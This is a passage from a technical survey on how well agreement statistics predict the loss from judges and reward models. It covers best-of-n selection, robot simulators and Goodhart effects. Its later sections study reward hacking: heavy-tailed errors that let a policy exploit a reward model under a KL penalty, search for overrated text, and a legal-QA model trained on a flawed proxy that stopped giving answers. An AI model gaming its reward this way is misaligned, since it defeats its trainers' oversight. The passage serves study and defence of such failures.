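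The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so across the whole data set they have no correlation with the prompt averages. The pooled Pearson correlation is therefore the sum of two terms:

pooled r = r(averages) × √(B₁B₂) + r(deviations) × √(W₁W₂).

Here B₁ and W₁ are the shares of the judge's variance that lie between and within prompts, and B₂ and W₂ are the same shares for the reference measure.

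In Landesberg's main data set, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lies between prompts. The pooled correlation therefore gives the prompt averages a weight of 0.77 and the deviations from them a weight of 0.22. The deviations have a correlation of 0.27, so they contribute only 0.06 to the pooled correlation of 0.47. If the judge's deviations had matched the reference perfectly and nothing else had changed, the pooled correlation would have been only 0.63.

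A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average reference score would have a pooled correlation of √0.81, or 0.90. That is almost twice the real judge's correlation, but the choice among answers to the same prompt would be random because their scores would all be tied.

### Landesberg's 5,000 prompts

The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt has four serious candidate answers. Two come from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100. The reference measure is a score between 0 and 1 that came with the data, though Landesberg notes that it is also only a proxy for quality.

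| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Mean within-prompt tau-b | 0.26 |
| Pairs of answers that the judge tied | 67% |
| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% |
| Pairs in the right order, counting unresolved ties as half right | 55.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random pick would have a top-1 accuracy of about 25%, so the judge's 31.6% is a small improvement. The judge recovers 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%).

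The table has two kinds of within-prompt statistic. The correlation of 0.27 pools the deviations from all the prompts, so prompts whose answers differ a lot count for more. The other statistic is the average of each prompt's Kendall's tau-b, which corrects for ties, and it weights every prompt equally. The two values happen to be nearly the same here.

In the normal model described earlier, recovery equals the correlation, and for a choice within a prompt, the within-prompt correlation applies. The pooled correlation predicts that this judge would recover 47% of the possible gain, while the within-prompt correlation predicts 27%, much closer to the actual 21%.

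Landesberg then ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and recovery is always closer to the within-prompt figure. But the five judges fall in the same order by pooled correlation as by recovery, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini switch places by within-prompt correlation. With only five judges, this could be luck. A pooled correlation may be good enough for choosing among judges tested on the same prompts, even though it overstates how much the chosen judge will help.

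The gap between the two correlations depends on how much the prompts differ. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, scored as right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates come from one model, so their quality may differ less than in a mixed set. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts, drawing four answers to each from the same Llama model and using GPT-5.2's grades as the reference. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.70 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, but its recovery was 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few to put much weight on the recovery figure.

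Developers sometimes calibrate a judge, which means adjusting its scores to match the reference more closely. Landesberg did this for all five judges with a method that never reverses the order of two scores. Their pooled correlations, the usual measure, rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points, so the judges were no more useful for choosing an answer.

Adding answer length to the calibration raised the pooled correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points. But it lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 3.7 points, because length broke many ties in ways only weakly related to quality.

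### Asking the judge to compare two answers

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which helps explain why it tied two thirds of the pairs. It may have been able to tell many of the tied answers apart even though it gave them the same score. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by showing the judge both answers at once and asking which was better, with a tie allowed.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
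|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same grade although the reference preferred one. When asked to compare the answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could often detect differences that its separate grades had not shown. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with a small difference in quality to 94.1% for pairs with a large one.

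Both methods judged the same pairs, so the comparison between them is fair. But the 61.2% is not a forecast for best-of-n in general, because the judge chose between only two answers. Also, 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. The judge almost always got these right, which raised the overall recovery.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. Comparing every answer with every other takes six calls to the judge instead of four. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% with the full set of comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 79.8% with separate grades and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. (The 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main study, another reason not to generalise from 40 prompts.)

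Landesberg concludes that direct comparison helps only if the judge's comparisons are accurate enough for the task. An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts with four answers had suggested otherwise, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3%. But hardly any of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. A team that plans to choose among four answers should therefore test its judge on sets of four.

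### One choice per task or one choice for all

Best-of-n selects a response separately for each prompt. A robotics team might likewise choose a different policy for each task, which Viola calls routing, or it might have to choose one policy for all of them, which Viola calls deployment.

All the policies face the same tasks, so the task averages cancel out whether we choose a policy for each task or one policy for all of them. The choice for each task depends only on the order of the policies' deviations from that task's average. Choosing one policy for all tasks also depends on the sizes of the deviations, because a large lead on one task can make up for small deficits on several others.

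Viola illustrates this with three evaluators that score policies A, B and C on three tasks. The first two appeared in the earlier discussion of Pearson's correlation and MMRV. Both have a pooled correlation of about 0.954, but Evaluator 1 loses 0.067 per task and Evaluator 2 loses 0.200. Evaluator 1 loses less because it reverses only one pair, B and C on the second task, where their true rates differ by 0.20. Evaluator 2 makes a mistake of that size on every task. The team would have lost less, 0.167 per task, by ignoring Evaluator 2 and using C, the best policy on average, for every task.

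Two proxies can have the same Pearson correlation with true utility even if one puts more pairs in the wrong order. Pearson's coefficient can also fall when scores are too high or too low without changing the order, so one reversal plus some of these harmless errors can lower it as much as three reversals.

Evaluator 3 ranks the policies correctly on every task, so its MMRV is zero and the team loses nothing by choosing a policy for each task separately. But its average scores favour B, the worst policy overall, and installing B for all three tasks loses 0.200. Its low pooled correlation of 0.171 is a useful warning in this case.

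A smaller example, from one of Viola's proofs, shows how a perfect order on every task can produce the wrong overall choice:

| | Real rate, task 1 | Real rate, task 2 | Real mean | Score, task 1 | Score, task 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The evaluator ranks the better policy first on both tasks. But it greatly understates Policy 1's lead on the first task and overstates Policy 2's lead on the second, so it ranks Policy 2 first overall, and choosing Policy 2 leads to a loss of 0.05. Tau and the Pearson correlation are both 1 within each task, but the pooled correlation is only 0.56. Correlating the two tasks' deviations together, as Landesberg does, gives 0.72, because that calculation also depends on the sizes of the leads.

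Viola proves that the same thing can happen with larger sets of policies. Suppose no other policy equals or beats policy A on every task. On each task, we add a large bonus to the scores of A and every policy that does at least as well there, which doesn't change the order within the task. A gets the bonus on every task, while each other policy misses it at least once, so A has the highest mean score if the bonus is large enough.

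An evaluator can therefore recommend the worst of these policies while its tau, pairwise accuracy and MMRV are perfect on every task. The value of a statistic based only on the order within tasks can't rule this out. Neither can an average of separate within-task Pearson correlations, because multiplying all of one task's scores by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

The possible loss depends on the policies. If one policy is strictly best on every task, an evaluator that ranks the policies perfectly on each task will also recommend the right policy overall. But in eight of the nine sets of real results that Viola studied in detail, even an evaluator with a perfect MMRV could cause a loss of more than five percentage points when used to choose a single policy.

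These are again worst cases, and the published evaluators did better. Three of the 11 that Viola examined lost nothing when choosing task by task, and those three lost at most 0.4 points when making a single choice for all tasks. The opposite failure occurred in the comparison of SIMPLER with AutoEval's real trials. The simulator's averages led to the right single choice, but choosing a policy for each task by its simulator score lost 41.5 points.

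Viola also proves that no single number can track both losses. In the table above, the evaluator has a loss of zero task by task and 0.05 on the single choice. Another evaluator might have a loss of 0.50 task by task and zero on the single choice. A statistic that improved whenever either loss fell would have to be better for each evaluator than for the other, which is impossible.

### WorldGym

The pooled correlation is more informative for one of the two decisions in WorldGym, a robot simulator built, like RoboWorld, from a video model and an automatic grader. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues) reports that success rates in the simulator correlate highly with real ones. Viola analysed the paper's results for three policies on 17 tasks, such as putting corn on a plate, with ten real trials of each policy on each task. The pooled correlation across the 51 pairs of policy and task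 is 0.785.

Viola then calculated the most that any evaluator with a given statistic, or a better one, could lose on these tasks. The losses are in percentage points of real success:

| Statistic | Worst loss, a choice for each task | Worst loss, one policy for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation of 0.785 | 44.7 | 0 |
| MMRV of 0.048, WorldGym's actual value | 7.1 | at least 52.1 |
| Perfect MMRV of 0 | 0 | 52.1 |

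An evaluator can make the wrong policy look best overall only if its errors close the gap between that policy's mean and the best policy's mean. With these results, that would take more squared error than a correlation of 0.785 allows. The error that this correlation does allow is enough to cause wrong choices on many individual tasks. MMRV limits those mistakes much better, but it doesn't measure whether the evaluator exaggerates the differences on one task and shrinks them on another.

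WorldGym's actual losses were small, at 1.2 points when choosing a policy for each task and zero when choosing one policy for all tasks. Both the losses and the limits are calculated as if the real success rates were exact, although each rate comes from only ten trials.

The right way to average depends on the decision. Landesberg accepts pooled statistics for comparing whole models over many prompts, but requires within-prompt statistics for choosing an answer to a prompt. Even for comparing models, a pooled correlation is often weak evidence. It guaranteed a single-policy loss within five points in only two of Viola's 11 comparisons, and it also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, which affect neither the choice of model nor the choice of answer.

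When choosing one policy for all the tasks, it makes more sense to average each policy's scores over the tasks and correlate those averages with the policies' average true utilities. Viola compared this method with the pooled correlation on 702 checks of automatic translation metrics. The correlation between averages guaranteed a loss within five points in 115 checks, and the pooled correlation did so in 31.

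Some papers also report a correlation across tasks for one policy at a time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs WorldGym's three policies on the same 17 tasks inside five video models. It reports a correlation over the 17 tasks for each policy and another over all 51 policy-task pairs. A single policy's correlation can help a team predict which tasks will be hard for that policy, but it doesn't help them choose between policies. If a simulator added 20 points to one policy's score on every task, that policy's correlation would stay the same, even if the extra points moved the policy from last place to first.

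## When the proxy is optimised after it has been checked

When people search for options with high proxy scores, or train a policy to produce them, they get options that were rare or absent when they checked the proxy. The tau from that check may be a poor estimate of how well the proxy ranks the new options.

### A rare answer with a high score

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model gives one of five answers to a prompt:

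| Answer | How often the model gives it | True utility | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy ranks a, b and c correctly but greatly overrates d and e. An ordinary check would hardly reveal this. The proxy correctly orders 94% of pairs of different answers drawn from the model, which is a tau of 0.88. A sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of not containing e. If the check instead weighted the five answers equally, tau would be zero, because the proxy reverses five of the ten pairs.

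The next table shows results for best-of-n as the number of candidates grows. Regret compares the pick with the best of the n candidates. The last two columns compare the picks that many runs of best-of-n on the same prompt would produce. Tau leaves out pairs of identical picks.

| Candidates | Mean proxy score | Mean true utility | Expected regret | Tau among picks | Pearson correlation among picks |
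|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.12 | -0.38 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.25 | -0.91 | -0.65 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.55 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.72 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

Searching more candidates improves the picks up to eight candidates, because the search finds c more often. After that, d and e increasingly replace c, and from 87 candidates on, the picks are worse on average than a single random answer. Regret rises from the start, even while the picks are improving, because the best candidate improves faster than the pick. Tau is already negative at eight candidates, where the picks are best.

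The Pearson correlation reaches zero almost exactly at the peak, and there is a reason for this. Suppose a policy shifts towards high scores by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(λ × score) and rescaling, with λ as the strength of the optimisation. Then

rate of change of mean true utility as λ grows = covariance of proxy score and true utility among the answers the policy gives now.

As long as the covariance is positive, more optimisation raises mean true utility, however low the correlation has fallen. Once the covariance is negative, further optimisation lowers mean true utility, though the policy may still be much better than it was at the start. Best-of-n follows this rule only approximately. Wahi also applied the exponential method to the five answers, and mean true utility peaked at 0.67 before falling to 0.40 at the strongest setting.

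Wahi's other proxy makes its worst mistake on the most common answer, a, which it scores at 0.90. Its tau on ordinary answers is -0.58, so a check on them would catch it at once. If each answer were counted once, its tau would be 0.20, higher than the tau of zero for the proxy that overrates d and e. A check on ordinary answers is good at finding common errors, but a strong search can make a rare error the usual result.

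Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that under best-of-n, mean true utility either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose Wahi's model had a sixth answer, as good as c, that it gave once in 100,000 tries and that the proxy scored highest of all. Mean true utility would peak at eight candidates, fall to about 0.11 at a thousand and climb to 0.90 at a million. Mean true utility can't change direction more often as n grows than true utility does from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. Across the five original answers, true utility changes direction once, at c.

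### How the tail of the error matters

Whether a search has this problem depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. An error of ten standard deviations practically never happens in a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but is rare rather than negligible in a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law. All the results in this part assume that the proxy score is true utility plus an error, and concern the options that score above a threshold as the threshold rises.

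*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* covers the case where true utility and error are jointly normal, including when they are correlated with each other. Let V be the variance of true utility, N the variance of the error and C their covariance. For a high threshold m,

mean true utility ≈ m × (V + C) / (V + N + 2C)

correlation ≈ (V + C) × √(V + N + 2C) / (m × √(VN - C²)).

Mean true utility grows in proportion to m, while the correlation falls as 1/m. The paper's condition that true utility varies more than the error is stricter than necessary. The result requires only that V + C is positive, meaning that the proxy and true utility are positively correlated overall.

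Suppose the error is independent of true utility and the overall correlation is 0.9:

| Options kept | Correlation among them | Mean true utility, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 3.03 |
| Top one in a million | 0.36 | 4.45 |

The correlation and tau both fall because the selected options have similar scores, so the errors largely determine their order. The paper calls this case benign because the selected options still get better.

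*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies heavier tails, mostly assuming that the error is independent of true utility. In one case, true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the overall correlation is again 0.9, the correlation among selected options falls to exactly zero once we keep only the top 14%. The mean true utility of the selected options then stays at 0.86, however much stricter the threshold becomes.

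With a power-law error, mean true utility first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without any selection. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold. The larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. This makes the correlation negative, though it later returns to zero.

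A correlation near zero among top scorers can therefore occur while true utility rises steadily (normal errors), stops rising (exponential errors) or loses all its earlier gains (power-law errors). A falling correlation does not by itself prove that optimisation is doing harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share √(1/r² - 1) of the options when the error may have a heavy tail, where r is the overall correlation. That is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule would be far too cautious if the errors were normally distributed. The tail of true utility also matters. If true utility and the error both follow power laws and the error has the lighter tail, nearly all the top scorers score highly because of their true utility, and the correlation among them approaches 1.

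The results can be worse when the error depends on true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but has a heavier tail for worse options. Mean true utility then falls without limit as the threshold rises. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, options with the least true utility tend to have the largest errors, so strict selection drives true utility down to its minimum. It reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always more dangerous.

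A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how much utility can be lost by choosing the option with the highest proxy score, even when the proxy correlates well with true utility. They compared 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm, using predicted user satisfaction as the proxy. The prediction underestimated how much past recommendations change what people ask for next. The correlation between proxy and true utility was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true utility of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

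### Penalties for moving away from the original policy

Developers who train a policy on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's answer probabilities have changed. If a share s of the policy's answers comes from a group to which the original model gave a small probability q, the KL divergence is roughly s × ln(s/q).

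Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the proxy score has a heavy tail. A policy can behave like the original model nearly all the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. To raise the average score by about one point this way, the policy must give an answer that scores t in a share 1/t of cases. The table compares a power law, under which the original model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, with a standard normal distribution. It also includes chi-squared divergence, an alternative penalty.

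| Score of the rare answer | Share of cases | KL, power law | KL, normal | Chi-squared, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Under the power law, the same gain in average score incurs a smaller KL penalty when it comes from more extreme answers. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty, while its true utility is no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Under the normal distribution, the penalty rises steeply and prevents this.

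The proof that such policies exist holds whether or not the error is independent of true utility, but the reassuring results assume independence. Under that assumption, if both error and true utility have light tails and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also point out that the bad policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them.

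They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for text that the reward model would overrate. If a model gave the best text they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This suggests that the tails are light in those reward models, but a different reward model could still have heavy-tailed errors.

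A KL penalty gives some protection if the errors have a known limit. Wahi shows that when all errors lie within a range of width M, the average overestimate can't grow by more than M × √(KL/2). This bound doesn't guarantee that the policy improves.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each probability and divides the result by the original probability. It applies the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. This could help with heavy tails because, as the last column of the table shows, the penalty for the rare answer now grows with its score. The average error can't grow by more than its original standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so the trick fails whenever the errors have a finite variance. In the paper's experiments, this kind of penalty prevented harmful optimisation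 better than the usual one in four settings.

Recent results for language models look more like selection with normal errors than like the heavy-tailed cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true utility, trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true utility that each small model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory of choosing among normal values predicts. Under that law, squaring the number of comparisons raises the peak gain by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising beyond that adds no true utility and risks exploiting errors.

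### Low average error, high regret

A reward model can have a low error on its test data and still lead to a policy with high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error on the test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a mismatch can occur.

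Wahi's five answers show how both statements can be true. To rank e above c, a proxy has to misjudge the difference between them by at least 0.8. The model gives e only 0.5% of the time, so a proxy that overrates e by 0.8 and is otherwise accurate has an average error of 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. This is the smallest average error that allows the mistake, so any average error below 0.004 rules it out. If the model gave e once in a million answers, the average error would have to be below 0.0000008. No single level of error is safe for every model, because the safe level depends on how rarely the test data contain the options that optimisation will find. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the original policy.

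*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy reward must correlate positively with true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one example, a few automated cars try to improve traffic flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise it made commutes longer. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

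Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that were useless from the start. Wahi's proxy that overrates the most common answer correlates negatively with true utility on ordinary answers, so the harm it does would not count as reward hacking.

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is also lenient. In the example with the rare error, Khalaf and colleagues' hacking threshold is eight candidates, but the picks remain better than the base policy's answers up to 86. At 64 candidates, the picks have lost almost half of their peak value but still don't count as hacked under this definition. This may suit a team that already uses the base policy and mainly wants to do better than it, but a team deciding when to stop training needs to know where the peak is.

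### Monitoring a proxy during optimisation

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how far true reward falls after its peak:

normalised drop height = highest true reward during optimisation - true reward at the end.

They first rescale true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Wahi's example, someone who stopped at 64 candidates would have a drop height of (0.68 - 0.35)/0.90, or 0.36. The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its drops are negative.

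Karwowski and colleagues optimised random proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and found that true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments. They explain the drop geometrically. At first, optimisation can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy reward, which also raises true reward if the directions that raise the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the policy reaches a limit on how often it can be in some state or take some action. It then has to move along that limit, and the new direction may lower true reward.

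The paper also gives a stopping rule for a team that knows the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops as soon as going further could lower any true reward within that angle of the proxy. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising.

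Drop height uses only average true reward, so a narrower range of options does not affect it. Noisy measurements can make it show a fall in true reward that did not happen. If true reward is constant and we measure it at ten points with independent normal errors of equal variance, the highest measurement will exceed the last one by 1.54 standard errors on average. Measuring the peak policy again with fresh data removes this bias. Drop height also cannot detect cases where optimisation stops helping but does no harm, as with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential errors.

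Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used two other measures while training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a final answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had grown until they reached the length limit, which may have cut off the final answer.

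One of the two measures is a rolling Pearson correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a window of 128 responses. Sahoo and Shenk expect it to be near 1 for a healthy proxy and to drift towards zero or below for a failing one. It stayed near zero for most of training and ended at -0.02, so it did not show when the model stopped giving answers. Each window pools eight responses to each of only about 16 prompts, so differences between prompts also affect the correlation.

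The rolling correlation is especially prone to false alarms from a narrowed range. With normal errors, it can fall from 0.90 to 0.36 while true utility keeps rising. It also becomes undefined if the policy improves until every answer is right, because true reward then no longer varies.

The other measure is the regret gap:

regret gap = rise in proxy reward - α × rise in true reward.

Sahoo and Shenk estimate α from the first 10% of training, as the covariance of proxy and true reward divided by the variance of true reward. They assume that both rise together during that period. If the two rewards are unrelated early on, α is close to zero and the regret gap is just the rise in the proxy. In the legal experiment, the gap ended at about 1.1. The regret gap isn't regret in the usual sense, because it doesn't compare the chosen option with the best one.

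The regret gap can also grow while optimisation is raising true utility. Suppose the errors are normal and independent and the policy changes little during the first 10%. The early variation is then mostly chance differences between answers, which makes α about 1. But if the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting for high scores raises true utility by only 0.81 points for each point of proxy score, so the gap keeps growing.

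The next table shows these measures for the normal case and for Wahi's example. The change in true utility and the regret gap are in standard deviations of true utility among ordinary options.

| | Normal errors, top one in a million | Wahi's example, 8 candidates | Wahi's example, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in true utility since the start | +4.45 | +1.09 | +0.14 |
| Drop height | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
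| Correlation among selected options | 0.36 | 0.00 | -1.00 |
| Regret gap | 1.04 | 0.42 | 1.74 |
| Slope of true utility on proxy score | 0.81 | -0.01 | -3.9 |

Drop height is the only measure that is zero in both cases where optimisation has done no harm. The regret gap is larger for the normal errors, where optimisation could safely continue, than for Wahi's eight candidates, where it should stop.

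The last row gives the slope of a straight line fitted to predict true utility from proxy score. It helps distinguish a narrowed range of scores from a failing proxy. With normal errors, the slope stays at 0.81 at every threshold, because selecting options by score doesn't change the average true utility at a given score. In Wahi's example, it starts at 0.96 and falls to about zero at the peak. If the correlation falls but the slope holds steady, the narrower range is the likely cause. The slope becomes harder to estimate as the scores get closer together, so a team needs more measurements of true utility later in the search.

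All these measures also depend on how the team defines true reward. Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and a missing answer as 0. Before training, the model answered 90% of the questions and got 56% of those right, for an average reward of about 0.10. Afterwards, it answered 11% and got 66% of those right, for an average of about 0.03. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by 43 percentage points, but the average reward fell by only 0.07 on a scale from -1 to 1.

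## Whether measured agreement predicts the loss

A bound on regret covers every proxy that could have a given tau, including many that nobody would build. To find out how well agreement predicts loss in practice, researchers take a set of real proxies and check how closely each agrees with a reference measure. They then use each proxy to make choices or train a policy, and record the loss. Finally, they compute a rank correlation with the proxies themselves as the options, to see whether higher agreement goes with lower loss.

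### Ten reward models, each in turn the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs. For each model they flipped a different share of the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Because the truth was a model, they could compute the "true" reward of any answer, which nobody can do with human judgement.

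They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that pairs a good answer with a bad one. They also optimised a small Llama chat model against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n with 1,280 candidates, and reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original model. To score the outcome, they used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

normalised drop ratio = (true reward after optimising the proxy - true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the truth - true reward at the start).

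A higher ratio is better, despite its name. If true reward starts at 1, reaches 3 when the policy optimises true reward and reaches 2.5 when it optimises the proxy, the ratio is 0.75, so optimising the proxy loses a quarter of the possible gain. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse. In best-of-n, the starting point is a random answer, so the ratio is the same as recovery. In reinforcement learning, the ratio can exceed 1 because the run that optimises true reward may not reach the highest possible value.

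Wen and colleagues write that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", which can mislead. They use the ratio as their measure of regret, and they mean that more accurate reward models lost less.

| Relation between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

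A tau of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time. The figure is 73% for reinforcement learning. The last row is for a developer who picks the most accurate proxy. It shows the average of one divided by the resulting policy's rank among the nine, which would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and about 0.31 if the developer chose at random.

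Wen and colleagues expected best-of-n to be more predictable because it is more stable and stays closer to the original model, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different losses. The results did not fit what independent normal noise in the proxy would produce, where accuracy determines how much true reward each extra point of proxy score brings (half a point at 75% accuracy). True reward hardly fell as best-of-n drew more samples when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth. But with a model trained on 15% flipped labels as the truth, true reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy.

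These conditions also favoured accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models shared a base model and training pairs, and differed only in the noise that Wen and colleagues had added. When the models differed instead in how much of the data they had learned from, the correlation was much lower. Wen and colleagues suggest that those models were too alike, and a narrow range of accuracy does make chance differences affect the correlation more. A developer choosing among several good reward models may face the same problem.

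An appendix adds the usual KL penalty. The two ways of judging accuracy then came apart:

| KL penalty | Kendall's tau | Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

With a penalty of 0.05, accuracy predicted the full ranking of outcomes better than with no penalty, but the most accurate reward model was less likely to produce the best policy. Without a penalty, tau was 0.40 in this experiment and 0.47 in the main one, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

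### Five answers instead of two

Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test itself. They sampled five answers per prompt, computed several statistics on them, and checked how closely each statistic tracked the outcome across reward models:

| Statistic on the test answers | Spearman correlation with outcome, best-of-n | Spearman correlation with outcome, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
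| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five answers | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Recovery in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.655 | 0.658 |

Most of the small improvement comes from the extra answers. Ties were rare, so tau and accuracy on the same five answers should rank the reward models almost identically, and the difference of about 0.01 between those two rows is probably sampling noise. The extra answers also made the result steadier, reducing the spread for best-of-n over 64 resampled test sets from 0.039 with two answers to about 0.015 with five.

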